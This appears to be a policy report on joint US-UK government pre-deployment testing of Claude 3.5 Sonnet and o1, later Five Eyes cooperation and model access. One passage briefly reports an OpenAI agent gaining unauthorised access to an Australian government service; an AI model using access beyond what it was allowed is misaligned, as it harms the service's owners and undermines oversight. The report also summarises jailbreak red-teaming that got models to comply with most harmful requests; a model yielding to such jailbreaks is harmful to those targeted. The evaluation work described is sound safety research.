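The British staff also worked through some of the failed tasks by hand to find out how much human help Claude needed. One task, which automated scoring would have recorded only as a failure, required Claude to exploit three weaknesses in turn. Claude consistently found two of them but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with extra hints.

The private tasks also let US AISI and UK AISI check whether Claude had memorised answers, which they couldn't have done with public tasks alone. They reported that Claude did slightly worse on the private hacking tasks than on the public ones, as it would if it had memorised some of the public answers. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the two sets of tasks were small and differed in other ways.

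To test AI development skills, US AISI used MLAgentBench, which measures how well a model can improve another AI system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting version, and 100% means matching the best human result. Claude scored 57.3%, 11 points above the earlier Claude, but with only nine tasks US AISI could not call the gap statistically significant. UK AISI used 14 families of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models. These tasks took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours.

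The safeguard tests produced the clearest result. US AISI gave Claude harmful requests from HarmBench, first plainly and then with each of four "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It used a second language model to grade how helpful each answer was, from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got the lowest grade, but with any of the four, at least half got a 4 or a 5.

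The automated grader was imperfect. US AISI compared the grades it gave to 50 answers with those given by US AISI staff. The two matched on 32 answers and were at most one grade apart on 47. Errors of that size could shift the averages a little, but the grader couldn't have scored refusals as detailed answers often enough to explain the result.

UK AISI used some of the same HarmBench requests and added a private set of requests about criminal activity, developed in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. One jailbreak, written for the earlier Claude and used unchanged, got the upgraded model to comply with 77.8% of the HarmBench requests on a single attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. Claude scored 60.6% on a set of hard science questions without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it, so the jailbreak did not make it noticeably less capable. When Claude was working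 as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the joint report followed on 18 December. The report covered biology, hacking and AI development but not safeguards. The institutes had tested a version without all the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so testing its refusals would have revealed little about the released model.

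On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks. It solved every task that any reference model had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. Like Claude, it solved none of the 16 hardest. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the attempts and advised US AISI on how realistic the tasks were and what each model might manage in real attacks. The NSA is the only intelligence agency that either report names as a participant.

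The biology results were less favourable. US AISI found that o1 seemed weaker than human experts on four of the five question sets and about level on reading tables. But when US AISI asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts on cloning too. US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to produce an answer rather than choose one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had been getting some of the multiple-choice questions right by elimination. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings.

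This early version of o1 had trouble using tools, which probably lowered some of its scores. On a group of British tasks in which the model has to notice whether its tools are faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better adapted to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

Scores also depended on how the testers set up each task. The upgraded Claude scored 57.3% on MLAgentBench in US AISI's November tests and 48.6% in December, when it was a reference model for o1. US AISI had changed the limits on the length of each attempt and the number of messages the model could send. The December results also cover one task fewer, but leaving that task out of the November average would not have lowered it. Two governments can't safely compare scores unless they know how each ran its tests, since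 one institute's score for the same model fell by nearly nine points in a month.

In both reports, the institutes warn readers not to take the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They called their findings preliminary and partial because they had tested a few subjects for a limited time. They had also spent much less on each task than paying a person to do it would have cost, so a determined user might get better results from the models. They advised against using the scores to rank products. Neither report mentions any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made in response to the findings.

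### What "joint" meant

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as "separate but complementary tests". Each institute chose and ran its own tasks and wrote its own sections of the report. They worked together on methods and interpreting the results, and both gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release. They did not calculate a combined score or give a joint verdict.

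US AISI adapted both Cybench and MLAgentBench to run in Britain's Inspect software. It tried four jailbreaks against Claude, including a public attack that UK AISI had modified and a private British attack that UK AISI also used in its own tests. Both institutes tried the private attack on the same three categories of HarmBench requests and found that it worked, though they graded the answers differently. This is the closest either report comes to one government repeating another's experiment.

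Of the six parts of evaluation capacity, the two countries shared test material and at least some results. Sharing the private jailbreak is better evidence of trust than using Inspect, because Inspect was already public, while anyone who had the jailbreak could have used it against a commercial product. The reports do not show that either institute shared its private hacking tasks, model access or secure computers with the other. They also don't show whether US AISI saw the unpublished British biology findings, which UK AISI could have shared if contracts and British secrecy rules allowed.

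### How much does a second set of tests add?

One reason to test jointly is that more tasks make a score more precise. In the o1 report, o1 solved 18 of 40 Cybench tasks, a success rate of 0.45. That score is uncertain mainly because another 40 tasks from similar competitions might have suited o1 better or worse. The standard error measures how much the score would typically change with a different set of tasks.

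Each task counts as 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it did not. For scores like these, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. In the o1 report the institutes divided the standard deviation by the square root of N − 1, where N is the number of tasks:

standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.080

The standard error works out to 8.0 percentage points, the same as the printed figure. The range within two standard errors of the measured rate, which should contain the true rate about 95% of the time, is 29% to 61%.

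Suppose that UK AISI had then run 40 independent tasks of the same kind, and o1 had again solved 45% of them. With 80 tasks in all, the calculation becomes:

standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 79) ≈ 0.056

The error falls by about 30%, from 8.0 points to 5.6, and the range narrows to between 34% and 56%, a useful but modest gain. Halving the error would take about 160 tasks, which four institutes of this size could supply.

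The calculation assumes that all 80 tasks come from one pool and measure the same thing, but the actual British tasks were easier than the American ones. The upgraded Claude solved about 31 of the 43 British tasks at the two lower skill levels, or 72%, compared with 32.5% of the American set, Cybench. The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. An average of the two sets would have a small standard error but would mostly reflect how many easy tasks the testers had included.

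Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids part of this problem. On Cybench, o1 solved every task that the upgraded Claude solved and four more, a lead of 10 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is about 5 points when the calculation accounts for the shared tasks, compared with about 11 when it treats the two scores as unrelated. An official who had seen only the American results could reasonably have concluded that o1 was better at hacking.

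In the British tests, by contrast, Claude led o1 by 90% to 79% on the non-expert tasks, a difference of about three tasks if the set was the same size as in November. The two leads nearly cancel out. Perhaps neither model was better, each was better at a different kind of hacking, or the British software suited o1 less well. The standard errors don't help decide between these explanations, because they leave out the effect of the software that each institute built around the model. The British tests were valuable here mainly because they cast doubt on a conclusion that the American tests seemed to support.

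### Joint work since 2024

The institutes had said they planned more extensive tests of Claude after its release. Judging by the titles in the UK AISI's list as of late November 2026, it has published only one more joint evaluation with the Americans. That one came out in July 2026, 19 months after the o1 report. The list could miss joint work that appears inside other reports or that the institutes kept private. It also leaves out the wider exercises that both joined, such as a pilot with Singapore.

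*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make its weights available for download by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July. Like the exercise that the two governments had promised in 2024, the assessment used a model that the public could already use. It was not a pre-deployment test, so the institutes did not need an American company's permission to examine an unreleased product.

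The institutes tested only hacking ability. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The most serious outcome in the benchmark is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

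They also used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, the same number as the network UK AISI was testing models on that May. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in.

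The two bodies worked more closely on this report than on those of 2024, or at least presented the work that way. They published a single set of results under both names without saying which of them ran each test. They also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so at least one of them had that kind of access. US CAISI had worked alone when it evaluated an earlier Kimi model, released in November 2025.

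Between the o1 and Kimi reports, the two bodies often worked with the same companies. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025), the UK AISI welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's published accounts of working with both institutes to find and fix weaknesses. This is weaker evidence of joint work than a common report, because two governments can each help the same company without sharing much with each other. Both institutes also belong to the International Network, which completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

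To repeat the 2024 tests, the institutes would need a developer willing to give both of them an unreleased model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a developer to do so. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the two companies whose models the institutes had tested together in 2024 would not let UK AISI test their new ones.

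## Did the intelligence alliance make US-UK testing possible?

When the American and British institutes jointly tested two unreleased models in 2024, their governments had been sharing intercepted communications for almost eighty years. The intelligence alliance could have helped in three ways. It could have obtained the models for the British testers. It could have supplied the trust, and the staff with mutually recognised security clearances, that the two sides needed to exchange results. Or it could have given the two governments a design to copy. The evidence is weakest for the first, which matters most because testers can't do much without access to the model.

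### Did the institutes copy GCHQ and the NSA?

Several news reports from April 2024 say the partnership between the institutes was modelled on the one between GCHQ and the NSA. SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024) attributes the comparison to a Financial Times interview with Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. Computing's *UK and USA sign joint agreement on AI safety* and Tech Monitor repeat it without naming a source, so all three may rely on the same interview. SiliconANGLE quotes Donelan on other subjects but paraphrases this remark, which leaves some doubt about whether the comparison was hers or a journalist's. Computing also dates the intelligence partnership to before the Second World War, but the two countries signed their agreement in 1946 and the NSA was created in 1952.

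The comparison does not appear in the official accounts. The UK government's published summary of the memorandum mentions neither agency, though the full text might. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of the "long-lasting special relationship", a phrase politicians use about trade and defence as well as intelligence.

The terms of the two agreements also differ. GCHQ and the NSA share by default, while the institutes share only what laws and contracts allow. The intelligence partners need each other's consent to deal with outsiders, whereas the 2024 partners committed to developing "similar collaborations with other countries". Both agreements involve common methods and staff exchanges, but so do many partnerships between research laboratories. If the paraphrase is fair, Donelan probably meant that two specialist bodies should work together closely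 and routinely, as GCHQ and the NSA do. The institutes may well have borrowed that idea, but not the rules on sharing and consent that make the intelligence partnership unusual.

### Security officials and clearances

The British institute has had ties to the security agencies since before it took its present form. In September 2023 its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), named its first seven advisory board members. Three held senior national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The others included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Keast-Butler and Collins were still on the board in 2024, according to the UK AISI.

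The taskforce said it made this choice because some of the risks it studied touched on national security. Such a board could explain threats and tell the taskforce whom to ask at GCHQ. But the board was only advisory, and the taskforce belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a civilian ministry. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and the science secretary.

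The institute's recruits from the intelligence agencies may have held clearances that American agencies would accept. Neither government has said how many did, or whether any used a clearance in joint work with the Americans. They had little reason to in the published tests of 2024, because the American institute used public benchmarks. The main limits on sharing the results were commercial, and a clearance doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

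Trust is harder to dismiss, as the shared jailbreak and an earlier exchange suggest. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that UK AISI had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with US AISI, and it credited the memorandum between the institutes. Findings about an unreleased model had therefore already passed from London to Washington. Officials in both capitals may have found it easier to agree because their countries had kept each other's secrets for decades, but the public accounts contain no direct evidence of this.

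*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a related argument about a possible joint project between the United States and its allies to build advanced AI. It suggests that Britain and Canada could contribute AI researchers and their "deep trusted relationships of intelligence-sharing" with Washington. That gives the Americans a reason to prefer certain partners in a future project, but it isn't evidence about how the testing partnership began.

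Clearances have probably become more important since 2024. The agreements that US CAISI announced in May 2026 support testing in classified environments, where a British visitor would need a clearance that Washington accepted. Companies also value testers with security expertise. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the national security knowledge that such tests require as "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. This helps explain why a company would prefer a testing body that works closely with its own country's security services. UK AISI would have that advantage through GCHQ even if GCHQ had never worked with the NSA.

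### Where the access came from

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised Britain access before the American and British institutes existed. UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of the three companies, according to The New York Times. By September of that year, the companies had committed to giving the Frontier AI Taskforce "deep model access", the taskforce reported. The memorandum between the two institutes followed seven months later.

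The American institute arranged its own access to models. It announced on 29 August 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum giving it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to give the companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration" with its British partner. The joint tests that autumn therefore depended on each company's willingness to deal with both governments. Later agreements followed the same pattern.

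| Company | Arrangement with the US body | Arrangement with the British government |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agreement of August 2024, later renegotiated | Promise of access in 2023, memorandum of February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Agreement of August 2024, later renegotiated | Promise of access in 2023, memorandum of July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement of May 2026 | Promise of access in 2023, memorandum of December 2025 |
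| Microsoft | Agreement of May 2026 | Agreement of May 2026 |
| xAI | Agreement of May 2026 | None known |

Microsoft is the clearest example, because it announced different agreements with the American and British bodies on the same day. It would develop ways of probing its systems for misuse and unexpected behaviour with the Americans, including shared datasets and procedures, and study high-risk capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations with the British. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) also reported the British agreement as a separate one. Microsoft would have had less reason to sign separate agreements if access passed automatically between the allies.

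Governments and companies can also change these terms by agreement. By May 2026 US CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The British memorandums are voluntary and vary in how much they promise. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models for 36 months. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* says only that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. When Anthropic signed its memorandum, it promised to keep working with UK AISI on evaluating capabilities and security risks.

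These deals cover more than testing. OpenAI's also includes possible investment in British data centres, and Google DeepMind's includes a version of its Gemini model for government departments. The companies therefore had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the British government, although Google DeepMind's memorandum states that signing it will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for government contracts.

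The best evidence that the US-UK partnership itself provided access to models is UK AISI's statement that the 2024 memorandum would let the two institutes share it, but no published test shows one institute passing a model to the other. When the institutes worked together on security weaknesses in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves supplied the detailed access, including non-public tools and information about safeguards, according to UK AISI. GCHQ reportedly got access to Anthropic's Mythos through UK AISI, whereas the alliance explanation would predict that the intelligence agency supplied the civilian institute.

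The alliance could still have helped indirectly. According to SiliconANGLE, Donelan told the Financial Times that Britain needed to work with Washington partly because the American government has more influence over the leading AI companies. A company that depends on Washington's goodwill may be more willing to show its models to a foreign government that Washington trusts. American requests in September 2026 put even British access to new models in doubt, so Washington's tolerance evidently mattered. But Britain's membership in the alliance had not changed since 2024.

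### Early money, early hiring and London

Britain also had more to offer the companies than most governments. It put £100 million into its testing body at the start, while the United States gave its own about $10 million. DSIT plans to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times what the American centre was due to receive for 2026.

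Most of the early effort went into hiring. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the ministry employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had a team with more than 50 years of such experience combined, including people from DeepMind and Microsoft. By 2024 the institute had over 30 technical researchers. It pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, though many staff turned down far more from AI companies.

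The taskforce also bought in expertise. Its first partners were private organisations, several of them American, and included no US government agency. One was ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The British institute was still using tasks adapted from METR's when it tested Claude in 2024. It therefore got some of its test material from an American non-profit, without needing an intelligence channel.

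London's AI industry made recruitment and meetings easier. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and OpenAI opened its first international office there in 2023. That office had more than 100 staff by July 2025, according to TechMarketView's *OpenAI and UK Gov sign new strategic partnership* (2025). Location doesn't fully explain British testers' access to models, because they also got Mythos from Anthropic, a San Francisco company. Even Google DeepMind's memorandum names Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, as the party.

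### Comparing ten governments

If alliance membership led to access, the other members should have access too, and comparable outsiders should not. The table compares the five members with Singapore, Japan, South Korea, France and the EU. The Singapore and EU budgets and the name of the French body come from Araujo and colleagues and date from October 2024. A dash means there is no comparable figure, and "none known" means no access has been announced, though it may exist.

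| Government | Five Eyes member | Testing body | Budget or staff | Home frontier developer | Documented pre-deployment access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | US CAISI | About $10 million for 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Yes, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | UK AISI | £66 million for 2025/26, about 100 staff | Google DeepMind, owned by an American company | Yes, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Mythos |
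| Canada | Yes | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | None | None known |
| Australia | Yes | AI Safety Institute, opened in 2026 | – | None | None known |
| New Zealand | Yes | None known | – | None | None known |
| Singapore | No | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | None | None known |
| Japan | No | Japan AI Safety Institute | – | None | None known |
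| South Korea | No | Korea AI Safety Institute | – | None | None known |
| France | No | AI Evaluation Center | – | Mistral AI, behind the leaders | None known |
| European Union | No | EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Mistral AI, as for France | None known |

Two of the five members have documented access, and none of the five outsiders does, but this is only weak support for the alliance explanation. If two of the ten governments had received access at random, both would be members in 10 of the 45 possible pairs, or 22%. The United States arguably shouldn't count, because it would have had strong leverage over companies on its own soil even without allies. Excluding it leaves nine governments, one of which has access, and the chance that a random pick would be one of the four remaining members is 44%. The ten governments are also not fully independent cases, since France belongs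 to the EU.

The table does show that Five Eyes membership isn't enough. New Zealand has no civilian evaluator and Australia's institute is too new to reveal much, so Canada is the most informative case. It has long-standing intelligence ties with Washington, strong AI researchers and an institute that has existed since November 2024, but no documented access to an unreleased model. Its institute has less than a tenth of the British one's annual budget, which fits the funding explanation. But the American centre shows that a government doesn't need a large budget if the developers are on its own territory.

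It is much harder to tell whether membership is necessary. No outsider in the table has documented access, but no outsider is known to have built a body with funding and a team similar to Britain's in 2023. The EU AI Office is perhaps the closest in funding, but it is also a regulator, so companies have different reasons to cooperate with it or keep their distance. If a Japanese institute had £60 million a year and no access, that would be good evidence for the alliance explanation, while if it did have access, that would refute the idea that only members can get it.

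The companies' early promises on testing covered governments both inside and outside the Five Eyes. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine companies agreed to arrangements for governments to test their new models before and after release, according to Out-Law's *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Ten countries and the EU took part, including four Five Eyes members and seven participants from outside the alliance, among them Japan, Singapore and France. New Zealand was absent. The companies were therefore willing in principle to have outsiders test their models. Britain seems to have stood out afterwards because it had a capable team ready and individual arrangements with the developers.

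The alliance has had the same five members since 1956, so membership alone can't explain why British access to frontier models began in 2023, grew until the spring of 2026 and came into doubt that September. Membership may still have helped throughout.

### What secrecy hides

In January 2026 the UK government was asked in Parliament whether UK AISI, which had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 before its release, had also had early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The access column in the table therefore shows the minimum access for Britain, and probably for others.

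This secrecy affects the alliance explanation more than the others. Companies like to publicise their agreements with governments, and ministries publish their budgets, so evidence for company consent and early spending is easy to find. Intelligence agencies rarely announce that they have vouched for a partner or passed on a report. The public record would look much the same whether GCHQ and the NSA had done nothing for the institutes or quietly helped them at every stage, so the lack of public evidence that the alliance helped is only weak evidence that it didn't.

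An outsider can't tell, for instance, whether UK AISI's unpublished biology results reached American agencies through classified channels, or whether American officials privately encouraged Anthropic to give the British access to Mythos. Sending results through classified channels would show that the alliance helped the two countries share what they had already learned. If Anthropic gave British testers access because an American intelligence agency asked it to, the alliance would also be responsible for that access, and the rival explanations would lose much of their support.

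## What do Canada, Australia and New Zealand share in?

Canada, Australia and New Zealand help write the alliance's public advice on AI and cyber-security. Canada and Australia also have agreements with Britain to exchange knowledge about AI testing. The published terms do not give any of the three access to an unreleased frontier model through an ally. Canada and Australia contribute research and some joint testing, but on the public record all three receive more evaluation capacity than they supply.

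### What the five states do together

The alliance's cyber-security agencies have issued joint guidance on AI since November 2023. The British and American agencies led the first guidelines, on building AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. They advise developers to release a system only after testing its security, for example by red-teaming. In January 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate led a guide for organisations that use AI, with partners including Germany and Japan. The NSA led two more guides, one in April 2024 on running AI systems built by others and one in May 2025 on protecting training data.

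Most of this guidance is about defending AI systems from attackers, who might steal a model or tamper with its training data, whereas government evaluators mostly study what harm a model could do to others. The guidance is also public, so New Zealand gains no more from reading it than Brazil does. Members probably gain more from drafting it, because their officials learn what the other agencies are worried about.

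On 22 June 2026 the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies, two of them American, predicted in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models would transform both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They urged business leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of these steps was new. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called the statement "light on details" and noted that it followed an American order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models.

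The agency heads gave no test results to support their prediction and did not name a model. The British and American signatories could have drawn on first-hand evidence, since both the NSA and GCHQ reportedly had access to Mythos by then. The signatories from Canada, Australia and New Zealand may have read their allies' results, or relied on colleagues' advice and company announcements. If they read the results, the alliance had shared one of the six parts of evaluation capacity with all its members. The agency heads mentioned sharing "cyber threat information" but not models or tests.

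Two months later, on 25 and 26 August, the five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) lists AI and national security among five priorities, alongside terrorism and organised crime. In the full text, published in the Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers wrote that they had "discussed" the implications of AI models for national security and public safety, as well as "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny". They did not commit to defining those characteristics, although some summaries say they did. Their countries had also "shared lessons from respective national artificial intelligence tabletop exercises".

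The five governments did commit to working more closely with industry, including on "enabling timely access to frontier models". They were therefore looking to companies for access, not to one another. They wanted the models to "support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security", which means using them more than testing them, although a government that had a model for defence could presumably test it too.

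None of this is joint evaluation. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imagined emergency to test the government's response, and they may not use an AI model at all. The same ministers agreed to "joint assessment on emerging threats" for terrorism, but to nothing similar for AI models.

The discussion of characteristics could still lead to joint evaluation. If the ministers later decided that any model able to complete the British institute's 32-step network attack needed scrutiny, all five governments would have a reason to run that test or get the result from an ally that had. The home affairs and security ministers would also have to involve other departments, since the Australian and Canadian institutes belong to industry ministries.

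### Canada

Britain and Canada announced a partnership on AI safety on 20 May 2024, six months before the Canadian AI Safety Institute opened, and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The table compares the terms in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) with those in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
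|---|---|---|
| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Explore staff exchanges |
| Computing | Share computing, including some of UK AISI's priority time on national AI computers | No mention |
| Evaluation | Share expertise to support existing testing | Hold regular exchanges on methods and explore coordinated evaluations |
| Sensitive information | No mention | Use Five Eyes channels where appropriate |
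| Access to companies' models | No mention | No mention |

The wording on staff became weaker. In 2024 the two governments said they would put measures in place for secondments, and 29 months later they were still "exploring staff exchanges". A few people may have moved between the institutes, but the later wording suggests there was no working secondment programme. The later announcement also doesn't mention shared computing, which the governments had promised earlier. That promise covered joint research, which doesn't need the secure system that a developer would demand for an unreleased model.

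The most important addition in 2026 was the promise to exchange information "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The official summary of Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States mentions no such route. For example, a British report on how a hostile group was using a chatbot could now go from GCHQ to the Communications Security Establishment, its Canadian counterpart, and then to a cleared official in the industry ministry. That official could use it to decide which tests the institute should run first.

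The Canadian institute's structure limits who could see such a report. Under originator control, Canada would need Britain's agreement to share it with the university researchers who do much of the institute's science, and they may not have security clearances anyway. The National Research Council is a government body, so it is more likely to take on work that depends on secrets.

"Coordinated evaluation activities" could mean several things. The two institutes might run the same test on a publicly available model and compare scores, which requires no company's permission. They might also divide the work, with Canadian staff writing questions and British staff putting them to an unreleased model. Canadian staff would need the developer's agreement to use such a model themselves.

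AI companies have reason to prefer that Canada receive test results rather than access to models. Each additional government with access takes up more of the developer's staff time and adds another place from which a model could leak. When the Canadian institute opened in 2024, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that leading AI firms had pushed the institutes to collaborate on testing so the firms would not have to submit to every one. If companies get their way, one or two governments will test each model and the rest will depend on what those governments can pass on.

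Canada has some capacity of its own. Its institute has C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. The institute's main research programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), about a quarter of that average. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada told its minister that the institute had also started 13 government-directed projects, on subjects that include deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous AI agents and new benchmarks. The institute signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, which may give it practice in working with a developer but not access to the leading models.

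Britain has benefited from Canadian research too. In July 2025 the two institutes signed a C$1 million partnership to fund work on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that four Canadian projects had joined the British-led programme, each receiving up to C$165,000 a year. These projects contribute ideas for making future models safer but do not supply tests of current ones.

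The Canadian AI Safety Institute's website lists no model evaluation that it ran alone and gives no staff numbers. The institute has taken part in joint tests through the International Network, contributing work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Its first blog post, published on 8 July 2026, is about what evaluators should share when they report results. Clear reporting matters to allies because an institute that can't run a test itself has to judge the result from the testers' report.

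### Australia

Australia's institute is newer and has less money. The government allocated it A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings released under freedom-of-information law. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that only A$3.5 million of this was for the first financial year. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked why Australia was spending so much less than Britain, whose institute had the equivalent of A$120 million a year. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute's capability would "evolve over time".

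The briefings describe a branch of the department with four teams but give no headcount. One team tracks emerging risks, another tests advanced models, a third advises government agencies, and the fourth works with regulators. The institute has no statutory powers, so, like its British counterpart, it can't require a company to hand over a model.

The Australian institute has unusually clear links to the intelligence world. Its advisory team handles contact with Australia's intelligence agencies, known as the National Intelligence Community, and the Australian Signals Directorate is one of its technical partners. Kate Conroy, whom the government chose to lead the institute, previously led AI work for the Royal Australian Air Force. If an American report about foreign hackers were relevant to one of its tests, the institute would know whom to ask for it. It is not publicly known whether its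 testers have the clearances to read such reports.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to have in-house testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026, but on 25 May its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described Australia's AI Safety Institute as "currently being established". By July, according to Charlton, testing had begun "with technical partners". Testing therefore probably started somewhat late, and the institute may have relied on the signals directorate or CSIRO, the national science agency, for work it had hoped to do itself. The evaluations that the institute describes on its website are joint exercises through the International Network.

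Britain is the most obvious source of help. Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The two institutes aim to share information about AI capabilities and risks, exchange good practice in testing, and do joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* puts more weight on cyber attacks than the Australian summary does, and adds that the agreement would "open the door to staff exchanges". Neither summary mentions access to models, joint pre-deployment tests or Five Eyes channels.

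Charlton described the benefits as flowing mainly to Australia. The British institute's "hard-won experience", he said, "will now flow directly into ours". Australia already had some of that experience, because its team includes people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind. Australia gained their practical knowledge of testing by hiring them, without a secondment or an intelligence agreement. Britain benefits too, because CSIRO leads a project on how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems, with support from the Australian institute and British partners.

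Australia also signed a memorandum directly with Anthropic in 2026. It covers joint safety evaluations and sharing findings about what Anthropic's models can do, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*. This is closer to model access than anything in the summaries of the British agreement, but Australia has no documented pre-deployment test so far.

A security breach may give Australia a stronger way to obtain AI test results than its allies have provided. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service that publishes Medicare statistics, and OpenAI told the government only months later. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that would work with the institute. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that frontier developers would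 have to accept third-party evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, or face significant penalties. Australia could then get some test results by law. The plan did not settle who would evaluate the models or how early in their development.

The breach also exposed a limit of sharing threat intelligence. The five agencies are good at collecting information on foreign hackers, but the earliest evidence of an AI agent's misbehaviour may be in its developer's own records. An ally can pass that evidence on only after the developer reports it or an agency finds it some other way.

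### Agreements with each other and with the United States

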